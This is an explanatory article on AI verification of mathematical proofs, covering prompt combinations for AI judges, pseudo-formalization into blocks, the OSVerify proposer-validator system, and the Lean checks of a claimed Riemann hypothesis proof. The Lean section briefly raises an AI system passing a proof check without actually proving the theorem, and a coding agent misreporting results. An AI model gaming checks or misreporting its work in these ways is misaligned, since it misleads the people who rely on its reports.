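The wording of the instructions mattered for every model. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model began rejecting sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model working this way finds an apparent problem in one step and misses features of the whole argument that would resolve it.

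The team read the flawed proofs that the smaller models had accepted and found two main errors in the grading. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it invented an argument to fill a gap, then passed the proof as if it had contained that argument. One of the team's new prompts makes use of the second error by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs.

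The team had an AI coding agent search for more prompts like this one. With the twelve it found, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, identified 137 of 140 known errors. With the strictest prompt alone, it identified only 108. But with some of these prompts the model rejected more than a third of sound proofs, so a second search aimed for a combination that would also pass sound proofs. The resulting combination uses twelve calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones, and a proof passes if at least eight calls judge it correct.

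This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their consistency by up to 15.9. Running the best single prompt twelve times did not work as well, and neither did merging all the prompts into one. Repeated calls to one judge tend to miss the same errors. In Sun's experiment, all three simpler checkers repeatedly passed the same faulty proof of a First Proof problem.

A small model with good prompts can come close to a large one in some respects when grading competition proofs. On the largest collection, the combined prompts gave GPT-OSS-120B a catch rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. GPT-5.2 had a catch rate of 95% but raised more false alarms. The collection includes the 200 proofs the team used to tune the prompts, which may slightly inflate the smaller model's results.

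The usefulness of such a judge depends on what share of the proofs it receives are sound. If only 10 of 100 proofs were sound, a judge with GPT-OSS-120B's rates would pass about 9 sound proofs and 13 flawed ones, so a proof that passed would more likely be wrong than right. If 90 of the 100 were sound, about 98% of the proofs that passed would be sound.

### Pseudo-formalization

Another approach changes what the judge reads. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method from Stanford that borrows the structure of a Lean proof but keeps ordinary mathematical language. The method rewrites a proof as a set of blocks, each with stated premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion.

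One map records which blocks use the conclusions of others. It must contain no cycles, since a cycle would mean a claim helped to prove itself. A second map records which blocks inherit premises from a larger block around them. For example, if a section begins "let S be a finite set", every block in that section may assume that S is finite.

The method has four steps:

1. **Rewriting.** A model divides the proof into blocks, with instructions not to repair or strengthen anything. In a separate check, the model compares the blocks with the original and sends back any rewrite that changes the meaning. In the tests on competition proofs, the rewriter had at most three attempts, after which the process went ahead anyway.
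2. **Checking each block.** The model sees one block, the premises it inherits and the statements of any other blocks it uses. It assumes that those statements are true, but must confirm that the block meets their conditions.
3. **Calibration.** In another call, the model compares the reported errors with the original proof and discards those that the rewriting created. It can also add errors that the block checks missed, and the user can set how strict it should be.
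4. **Repetition.** The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run passes it.

Repetition catches more errors, but false alarms add up across runs just as they do across the steps of a long proof.

The method works in blocks because models tend to do worse on longer text. Suppose no part of any block is longer than L, and premises pass down through at most D levels. The paper shows that the text needed to check one block is then at most proportional to L(L + D + 1). This bound does not depend on the number of blocks, so a longer proof can be split into more blocks without making each check longer.

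### A three-block example

Here is a short faulty proof that if n is an odd whole number, then n² − 1 is divisible by 24.

| Block | Premises | Conclusion | Proof | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n is odd | n² − 1 is divisible by 8 | n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1). These factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4. | Pass |
| B | n is odd | n² − 1 is divisible by 3 | Since n is not a multiple of 3, either n − 1 or n + 1 is. | Fail |
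| C | n is odd; results of A and B | n² − 1 is divisible by 24 | 8 and 3 have no common factor, so their product divides n² − 1. | Pass |

Block B uses the premise that n is not a multiple of 3, which was neither given nor proved. The claim fails for n = 3, where n² − 1 is 8. Block C passes even though its conclusion is false, because its checker takes A and B as given and the step from them to C is valid. One failed block is enough to reject the proof, and the auditor knows where to look.

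A judge reading the whole proof might miss the gap, because the argument closely resembles a correct and well-known one about prime numbers greater than 3, none of which is a multiple of 3. A model that recognized the well-known argument could fill in the missing condition itself, as the smaller models did in the study by Naik and colleagues.

The Stanford team reports an error in a proof of a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. One block had shown that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later block treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The block checker had the two statements side by side and flagged the unjustified inference.

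### Results on competition proofs

The team compared the block method with an ordinary judge on the 200 proofs in *Hard2Verify*, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. After eight runs, each found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It also found every faulty step in a larger share of the proofs.

The block method's advantage was less clear when the team asked only whether a proof contained any error. It caught more faulty proofs than the ordinary judge, but the share of its rejections that were correct was not always higher.

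The block method makes many more calls than an ordinary judge, so the team tested whether the extra calls alone explained the gain. They had the model check each original step separately, giving it the whole solution each time. This took about as many calls per run as the block method, but it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per proof, to find as many faulty steps as an ordinary judge found in one call.

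### Errors that authors later corrected

To test the method on research mathematics, the team built ArxivMathGradingBench from papers on arXiv, a preprint server where authors can post a corrected version of a paper with a note on what changed. The team searched for notes that mentioned fixing a lemma, theorem or proposition, and checked by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. The checker reads the uncorrected version. In one note, the author says that the proof of a lemma was wrong, that this affects the main result, and that they don't know whether the result is true.

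These errors were much harder to find. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of them. The block method still found more of the known errors than the ordinary judge and raised fewer flags that matched no known error. On a subset of 35 papers, its advantage held for the smallest, middle and largest versions of GPT-5.4.

Both methods flagged several places per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes, because the authors' notes cover only the errors they noticed and chose to mention. The benchmark therefore can't measure the false-alarm rate exactly. It also can't measure how well either method detects errors nobody has noticed yet, which may be harder to find.

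The team scored the flags in two ways. Suppose an author's note says that Theorem 1 was wrong, and the checker flags Proposition 1.1, which is part of the proof of Theorem 1. Inclusive scoring counts this as a match, while strict scoring requires the checker to name Theorem 1. Neither gives credit for flagging a theorem that relies on Theorem 1.

Inclusive scoring can give a checker credit it hasn't earned, since the real mistake might have been in Proposition 1.2. Strict scoring penalizes a checker for being more precise than the author's note. The main results use inclusive scoring, which seems the better choice. On the 35-paper subset, the block method's lead was larger under strict scoring.

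Both kinds of scoring depend only on an error's location, so a checker can get credit for flagging the right lemma for the wrong reason. The team therefore ran a smaller test on 16 First Proof submissions, in which a flag had to match the referees' explanation. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method found 66% of the 24 errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary judge. About three-quarters of each method's flags were right. Only three of the 16 proofs were sound, so the test provides little evidence about how often the block method rejects sound proofs.

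### Blocks judged out of context

Suppose the theorem in the three-block example were about odd numbers that are not multiples of 3, and the rewriter dropped the condition about multiples of 3. Block B would fail even though the original proof was sound. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that judge parts of a proof in isolation, and their own checker has access to the full solution.

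Fang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Graph of Verification* that giving a checker only the premises it needs reduces distraction, but picking out those premises is unreliable in ordinary prose. For loosely written arguments, they prefer to check about a paragraph at a time and supply everything already verified. The checker then has more to read but is less likely to lack a premise.

The Stanford team addresses this problem with the calibration step. The team instructs the calibrator to grade the original proof and to treat the rewrite only as evidence. In the altered example, the calibrator should find that the original theorem contains the missing condition and clear block B.

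The team's experiments suggest this step is essential. When they removed it and accepted every flag from the block checks, the method did worse than an ordinary judge. The objection therefore holds for blocks judged alone but is much weaker against the full method. Nie and colleagues improved the results further by adding a separate check to confirm each proposed error.

However, the calibrator has to read the whole original proof along with the rewrite, so the limit on text length applies only to the block checks. On a very long proof, the calibrator could have the same difficulty that the blocks were meant to avoid. The rewriter must also read everything, and if it repairs a gap without marking the change, the block checker will have nothing to flag. Comparing the rewrite with the original guards against this, though removing that comparison made only a small difference on the competition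 proofs.

Newer models now outperform all those tested in the two grading studies and the pseudo-formalization experiments, which included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Current judges would probably score higher, but they still miss errors. Nie and colleagues report that twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro failed to catch a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

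## OSVerify: one agent proposes errors, another confirms them

OSVerify, an open-source system that a Stanford team released in October 2026, did find the mistake in the Manin draft. It divides an AI judge's work between two agents. A proposer searches the proof for possible errors, and a validator decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the result. Nie and colleagues designed the system for research in which AI produces candidate proofs, few of them sound, faster than experts can read them.

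### Reviews per sound proof

Accuracy is a poor measure of a checker when few proofs are sound. If 5% are sound, a checker that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. The team instead caps the false-alarm rate, at 5% for example, and looks for the highest catch rate within that cap, an approach they call one-sided verification. They cap false alarms because rejecting a sound proof may lose a discovery, while passing a faulty one wastes some of an expert's time.

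The cost in expert time follows from a short calculation. Suppose N proofs arrive and a share p of them is sound. The checker passes pN × (1 − false-alarm rate) sound proofs and (1 − p)N × (1 − catch rate) faulty ones, and an expert reads everything that passes. Dividing the total by the number of sound proofs passed gives:

reviews per sound proof kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − catch rate) / (p(1 − false-alarm rate))

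The 1 stands for the review of the sound proof, and the fraction is the number of faulty proofs the expert reads for each sound one.

The table applies the formula to catch rates from FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 proofs the team assembled from both rounds of First Proof. Voting means asking an AI judge about the whole proof 16 times and rejecting the proof if enough verdicts are negative. All three checkers use gpt-oss-120b, and the calculation assumes a 5% false-alarm rate for each.

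| Checker | Catch rate | Reviews if 5% of proofs are sound | Reviews if 50% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 62.3% | 8.5 | 1.4 |

OSVerify saves the expert more than four reviews per sound proof compared with voting when sound proofs are rare, but the choice of checker makes little difference when half the proofs are sound.

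The formula also shows why the team needs a separate cap on false alarms. Suppose a checker caught 99% of faulty proofs but also rejected half of the sound ones. If 5% of proofs were sound, the expert would need only about 1.4 reviews per sound proof kept, but the team would lose half of the discoveries.

### Splitting, proposing and validating

In OSVerify, a model first splits the proof into two consecutive parts at a suitable place. It then splits each part in the same way, stopping when it reaches a set depth or judges a part too small to divide. At depth two there are up to seven pieces to examine, namely the whole proof, its two parts and their four subdivisions.

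The proposer looks for errors in every piece. Each time, it also receives the problem and the complete proof, so it is less likely to fault a passage for lacking a premise that appears elsewhere, a risk seen with pseudo-formalization. It is instructed to quote the suspect text, explain why the step fails and show how the error affects the final result. It should ignore gaps that a competent reader could fill without a new idea. It may report that the answer is incomplete, for example because a solution gives a construction but never shows that it is the best possible, only when it examines the whole proof, since a fragment would nearly always look incomplete.

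A search this broad produces many bad objections. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that, on a benchmark of known errors in published papers, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's objections were correct. The models tested are now old, but their low precision shows why a second agent needs to check the proposer's objections.

The validator receives the problem, the full proof, the relevant piece and one proposed error. It gives one of three labels:

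- **Not real:** the objection misreads the proof or is itself wrong. If the objection relies on a counterexample, the validator must check that the counterexample meets every condition of the claim.
- **Minor:** the error is real but does not justify rejecting the proof.
- **Substantial:** the error invalidates the proof.

In the main experiments, OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error. The error's score is the share of runs that label it substantial. The proof's score is the highest score of any of its errors, or zero if the proposer found none. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

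Suppose the proposer raises two objections to the last section's faulty proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every odd n. The first is that the proof doesn't explain why one of two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, and one of the 16 runs classifies this as substantial. The second is that the proof assumes n is not a multiple of 3, and 15 runs classify this as substantial. The proof's score is the higher of the two fractions, 15/16. Averaging them would give only 8/16, even though a single fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof.

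Taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely with each extra error the proposer reports in a sound proof. But the proposer can report far fewer errors than a long proof has steps. On the 200 proofs in *Hard2Verify*, it reported about 3.4 errors per proof.

Liu, a co-author of OSVerify, advises people using AI agents for mathematics to supply references as LaTeX or Markdown files instead of PDFs where possible. Doing so would also help avoid false alarms like the one over the missing overbar.

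### Training the validator

The team also trained a version of the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, mostly from competition problems. They labeled errors proposed in sound proofs as not substantial. Errors proposed in faulty proofs were harder to label, because the proposer can raise an invalid objection even when the proof is wrong. For these, the team showed the untrained validator a reference answer and kept an error as substantial only if at least three of five runs agreed.

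The team trained the validator with reinforcement learning and left the proposer unchanged. The validator judged each example eight times and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely. When the team skipped the screening of errors from faulty proofs, the catch rate fell from 62.3% to 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval and from 89.6% to 84.8% on a set of Putnam competition problems.

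### Why a named error is easier to judge

Someone looking for an error has to consider every step and condition, while someone confirming a named error has only one claim to test. Nie and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often failed to locate a reasoning error but could correct it when given its location.

They tested the idea on FirstProof-Eval with gpt-oss-120b, using 15 votes per decision. They measured AUROC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen bad item higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. The 0.90 means that a substantial error usually scored higher than a minor or imaginary one.

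This comparison probably overstates the advantage. People labeled which proofs were sound, but GPT-6 Astra labeled which proposed errors were substantial, so part of the higher figure may come from agreement between two AI models. The 0.90 also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the error. Better evidence comes from testing the complete system on the same proofs as voting, with human labels for both.

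### Results on three benchmarks

The team used three sets of proofs:

| Benchmark | Faulty | Sound | Where the proofs came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 50 | Faulty AI answers and official solutions to Putnam problems |
| *Hard2Verify* | 163 | 37 | AI answers to olympiad questions |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35 | 17 proofs by people, 39 by GPT and Gemini models, and 38 that companies and academic teams had released |

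While preparing *Hard2Verify*, the team found that five of the 42 solutions its expert annotators had passed were faulty. One solution, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, relied on the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. If one rectangle fills the top half of a square and two sit side by side below it, the cut between the lower two stops halfway up. An independent human expert confirmed the five corrections.

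The next table gives catch rates under a 5% cap on false alarms.

| Checker | Putnam100 | *Hard2Verify* | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reject only if all 16 judgments do | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
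| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means the checker broke the cap, so the only policy allowed was to pass every proof. With gpt-oss-120b, rejecting a proof when any of the 16 judgments was a rejection also broke the cap in nearly every test.

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify reduced the number of faulty proofs that experts would have to read by 46% on average compared with voting, and by 57% with the trained validator. OSVerify beat voting with both models on all three sets, though only slightly with GPT-5 mini on *Hard2Verify*.

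The Putnam100 results may partly reflect checkers recognizing style, because all the sound proofs are official solutions and all the faulty ones are by AI models. The trained validator might have learned this shortcut, since its training data included other proofs from the same Putnam collection. The validator's gain was much smaller on FirstProof-Eval, where the increase from 58.0% to 62.3% amounts to catching two or three more faulty proofs. The reported error margins come from resampling the models' judgments on a fixed set of proofs, so they don't show how much the results would change with different proofs.

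The team deliberately chose weak models to imitate research, where problems can be too hard for the checker to solve reliably itself. Newer models would probably catch more errors.

The results also look somewhat better than they would be in use, because the team chose the thresholds on the same proofs it used for evaluation. On FirstProof-Eval, the 5% cap allows a checker to reject one of the 35 sound proofs, and a new user would have to choose a threshold without knowing which proofs are sound. When the team set the threshold using 100 separate sound Putnam solutions (a later section explains the method), OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 faulty proofs in Putnam100 and wrongly rejected two of the 50 sound ones. Under the same procedure, voting caught none, because no number of votes out of 16 was high enough to meet the target.

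### Depth, votes and other checkers

Splitting the proof more finely raised the catch rate, but most of the gain came by depth two. Many Putnam proofs were too short to split much further, while the longer FirstProof-Eval proofs could be split more.

Extra validator runs helped most when the team allowed no false alarms. On FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 to 30 runs per error raised the catch rate from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5 mini. When the cap on false alarms was 10%, a few runs were usually enough.

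Extra votes on whole proofs helped much less. Under the 5% cap, voting's catch rate on FirstProof-Eval stayed at 35.6% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64. If a judge has a 20% chance of rejecting a faulty proof, more votes estimate that chance more precisely but don't raise it. OSVerify can use extra computing to look for errors in new places.

OSVerify needs a fair amount of computing. On *Hard2Verify*, splitting, proposing and validating together used about 187,000 tokens (word fragments) per proof, nearly half of them for validation. Voting did no better with the same number of tokens in any comparison the team showed, so OSVerify's lead doesn't come just from using more tokens. Liu estimates that checking a paper or proof takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription quota.

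The validator can also filter the errors that other checkers flag. On *Hard2Verify*, the team added it to two other checkers and compared the results with those from voting on the same checkers' outputs.

| Source of proposed errors | Cap on false alarms | Catch rate with voting | Catch rate with OSVerify's validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between several models | 0% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Debate between several models | 5% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
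| Pseudo-formalization | 0% | 0% | 92.6% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 5% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

The jump from 0% to 92.6% overstates the improvement. Voting with pseudo-formalization already caught 89.6% of faulty proofs when it was allowed to reject one sound proof, and it scored 0% only because it had no useful threshold when it was allowed to reject none. The last row is more informative, because 94.4% is well above the 84.7% that OSVerify reached with its own proposer. Checking a proof in rewritten blocks evidently finds errors that splitting the original text misses.

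### Eleven preprints

For work on real papers, the team switched to stronger models. It ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its field. Their subjects include Kakeya sets in four dimensions, distances between points in the plane and the quantum geometric Langlands program. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The main conclusions of all eleven papers still held after revision.

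That result is little evidence of how often the rest of October's 722 manuscripts are wrong, since papers on central problems are not a random sample. Nie and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for the review.

These cases differ from the benchmark task because the papers' conclusions survived. Filtering out all eleven papers would have discarded eleven results that still stand. When experts already intend to read a paper, the list of objections is more useful than the verdict, and minor errors are worth reporting too. OSVerify has also found mistakes in papers submitted to or published in leading journals, prompting revisions.

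### The Manin constant and a proof that failed twice

The Manin constant compares two natural ways of setting a scale on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve that number theorists study closely. The conjecture is that for a standard choice of curve the constant is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On the Manin Constant*, prove it and document how they used AI at each stage. (Ping Nie is a different person from Fan Nie, who worked on OSVerify, but Shurui Liu belongs to both teams.)

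Early in October the AI agents claimed to have solved the conjecture, but the authors found that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. After further prompting, ChatGPT-6 Pro produced a full proof, and another set of agents then found a cleaner one. Chi put the cleaner proof through the twelve AI reviews that found no mistakes.

Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. It found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system built around a prime p. The error affected three places in the paper, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A second run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

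The division of labour probably helped, since an older model found an error that newer ones had missed. But this is one error in one paper, and an OSVerify run makes many separate calls, so the comparison is not controlled.

Liu describes a similar case with a worse error. Q. Tang had used AI to write a proof of a conjecture that Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then caught another error, which invalidated the repaired proof. A repair adds new mathematics, so an auditor should check the repaired proof as if nobody had reviewed it before.

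### What a pass is worth

When OSVerify rejects a proof, it quotes a step and gives a reason, and an expert can often judge the objection without reading the rest of the proof. When it passes a proof, the expert has nothing comparable to check. The proof may be sound, but the proposer may also have missed a fatal error, or the validator may have dismissed it. Running the validator more times can't recover an error the proposer never named.

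On *Hard2Verify*, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b caught 84.7% of the 163 faulty proofs and passed about 25. The catch rate stayed the same when the cap on false alarms rose from 5% to 10%, and training the validator didn't improve it. Nie and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the proposer. The results with pseudo-formalization suggest that an auditor should search for errors in more than one way before trusting a pass. An auditor could also plant errors in sound proofs from the same field, as Ospanov and colleagues did with olympiad solutions, and count how many the proposer identifies.

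A pass also gives little assurance when few of the incoming proofs are sound. At 9.4 reviews per sound proof kept, a proof that passes has only about an 11% chance of being sound, so a pass is mainly a reason for an expert to read the proof.

The meaning of a pass also depends on the standard in the validator's instructions. For *Hard2Verify*, a missing nontrivial argument counts as substantial even if the final answer is correct. For FirstProof-Eval, the instructions accept an expert's sketch. An omitted lemma counts as minor, even if it would be hard to supply, as long as the proof states the claim, gives a coherent route to it and shows no sign that the route fails. AI systems often give too little detail on the hardest lemma, and under this standard a proof could pass with that lemma unproved.

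*Automorphic commutator relations in relative geometric Langlands* (2026) makes sensible use of a pass from OSVerify, as the signal for an AI agent to stop and hand its proof to a person. The agent (Rethlas) and OSVerify, both running GPT-6 Astra, took about an hour to produce and check a proof of an open conjecture. OSVerify reviewed the final version as a whole and in ten segments and flagged no outstanding issues. The author then verified the proof personally and rewrote parts of it. The author's check was especially valuable because the same model had written and reviewed the proof.

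Lean checks every step of a formalized proof, so nobody has to suspect the faulty one first. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took eight days to formalize nearly a whole paper. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them.

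## The Riemann hypothesis: checking a proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code instead of a paper. Nobody had read the whole proof, but the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, logged the checks and their running times in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

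In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. Alpöge's library proves the hypothesis and four further theorems, including the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to the zeta function.

The code is 17,374,215 lines long, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge says his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading them at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days, and research mathematics is slower to read than that.

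### A statement that already existed

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard explained in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), how to interpret the claim that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. He advised running some tests first if an AI system wrote the code, because such a system may find a way to pass the check without proving the theorem. He asked whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The joint statement answers these four questions in order.

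The first was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. It says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 (`s.re = 1 / 2`) whenever three conditions hold:

- `riemannZeta s = 0`, so s is a zero of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, so s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that list. In Lean, n starts at 0.
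- `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere, so the statement leaves that point out.

A number theorist can check this in a few minutes. Alpöge also could not adjust the wording to suit his proof. Most new theorems have no ready-made statement like this, so someone has to write one and check that it matches the intended theorem.

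### What each check rules out

**Compiling.** Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files in Lean without errors. This rules out missing or broken parts in the library, but not much else. A Lean author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and the file will still compile, with only a warning. An author can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. If any of the 175,187 files had assumed the Riemann hypothesis under another name, or had used `sorry` in a step that the theorem needs, the list would show it. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

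Lean files can run programs while they compile, which is how Lean automates tedious steps. A malicious or faulty program could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. Sutherland therefore replayed the proof by sending every compiled file through the kernel again.

A stronger version of this check uses an export, which is the finished proof written out as plain data. The export is about 62 gigabytes and contains definitions, statements and proof steps, but no code that could run. Dozens of people compiled the library and reported getting the same export. If the file contains a valid proof of Mathlib's statement, the hypothesis is true regardless of where the file came from.

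**Comparing the statements.** A Lean library can define its own terms, so a familiar name may not have its usual meaning. Suppose a library defined its own `riemannZeta` that always equals 1. The line of code claiming that all its zeros have real part 1/2 would look right, but it would be true only because the function has no zeros, and proving it would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems without proving them. Two independent tools, `comparator` and the compare mode of a checker named con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorems match the ones in that file. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there.

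**Running other checkers.** Buzzard's post notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the usual remedy is to run versions of Lean's kernel written in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. One such checker, nanoda, is written in Rust.

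More kernels don't help if the fault lies in Lean's logic itself. If the rules allowed someone to prove a contradiction, every kernel that implemented them correctly would accept it. To address this, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

The table shows the status of the checks on Alpöge's original files. The results come from Sutherland's log of November 20 unless the table lists another source.

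| Check | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all files | Passed with no errors | Finished on the day of release |
| List the axioms | Three standard axioms only | Not given |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All 175,187 accepted | Finished about 95 minutes after compiling did |
| Compare the five statements | Both tools report a match | Not given |
| nanoda on the export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
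| con-leche on the export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | All 175,187 accepted, five of them on a second run | Not given |
| con-ron on the export | An older version declined the file; the joint statement lists con-ron among the checkers that ran | Not given |
| Lean's own kernel on the export | Still running on November 22; the joint statement also lists this kernel | More than a day |

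The five modules that needed a second run of lean4lean contained long computations that hit its default step limit, and they passed once Sutherland raised it. The older con-ron declined the file because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, not because it found an error. Several people were running checks at once, so the joint statement may rely on runs that Sutherland's log doesn't cover. ixbt.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that his run of Lean's own kernel was unfinished on November 22.

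A second proof made these loose ends much less important. On November 25 Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a far shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, produced with colleagues and Claude. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by the next day all six kernels had accepted it, including con-ron and two settings of Lean's own kernel. The run took five hours, and he had to do it without the sandbox that normally isolates the code, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

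### Why length matters so little

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the library by pengowray (2026), two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One defines four of the statements, and the other proves those four and Mathlib's version of the hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. An auditor needs to understand the statements and trust a checker, but doesn't need to evaluate the other files.

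No human or AI referee could check a proof this long as reliably as Lean's kernel does. The export contains about 1.47 million declarations, meaning definitions, theorems and similar items. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that the referee missed, the chance of at least one missed error would be about 77%. Lean's kernel applies the same few rules every time, so if the code for a rule is correct, it is correct on every use. Doubling the length of a proof therefore roughly doubles the computing time but adds little to the risk of a missed error.

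A proof's length does add a little risk, because a longer proof is more likely to use some rare feature of Lean, and programmers are most likely to have left bugs in the code that handles rare features. The step limit in lean4lean and the definition that the older con-ron could not handle are both examples. These problems led to a delay and a failure to give a result, but a worse bug could have let an error through. This is a good reason to run several checkers on very long proofs.

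### What still needs trust

The first things to check are the definitions behind the statement. Mathlib states the hypothesis in one line, but that line depends on its definitions of the zeta function, the complex numbers and much else. Alpöge's theorem and the challenge both use these definitions, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal a mistake in them.

There is good evidence that the definitions are right. Loeffler and Stoll used this part of Mathlib to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

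Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but it leaves out possible errors in the definitions and in anything the programs share. Several of the programs read the same export, so they depend on the tool that wrote it. The replay of the compiled files doesn't use that tool, so a serious fault in the tool is unlikely to matter.

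The formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron cover only the checkers as written, while the program that runs also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. A hardware fault could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, but it would have to do so on different machines at MIT, Waterloo and elsewhere.

A less obvious weakness is that Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose employee was making the claim. If the agent had misreported a result, it could have misled them both. But they published their methods and results, and dozens of other people compiled the library. Anyone with a 64-thread machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of a problem was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la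 pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, and the evidence seems to support his estimate.

### Correct but not yet understood

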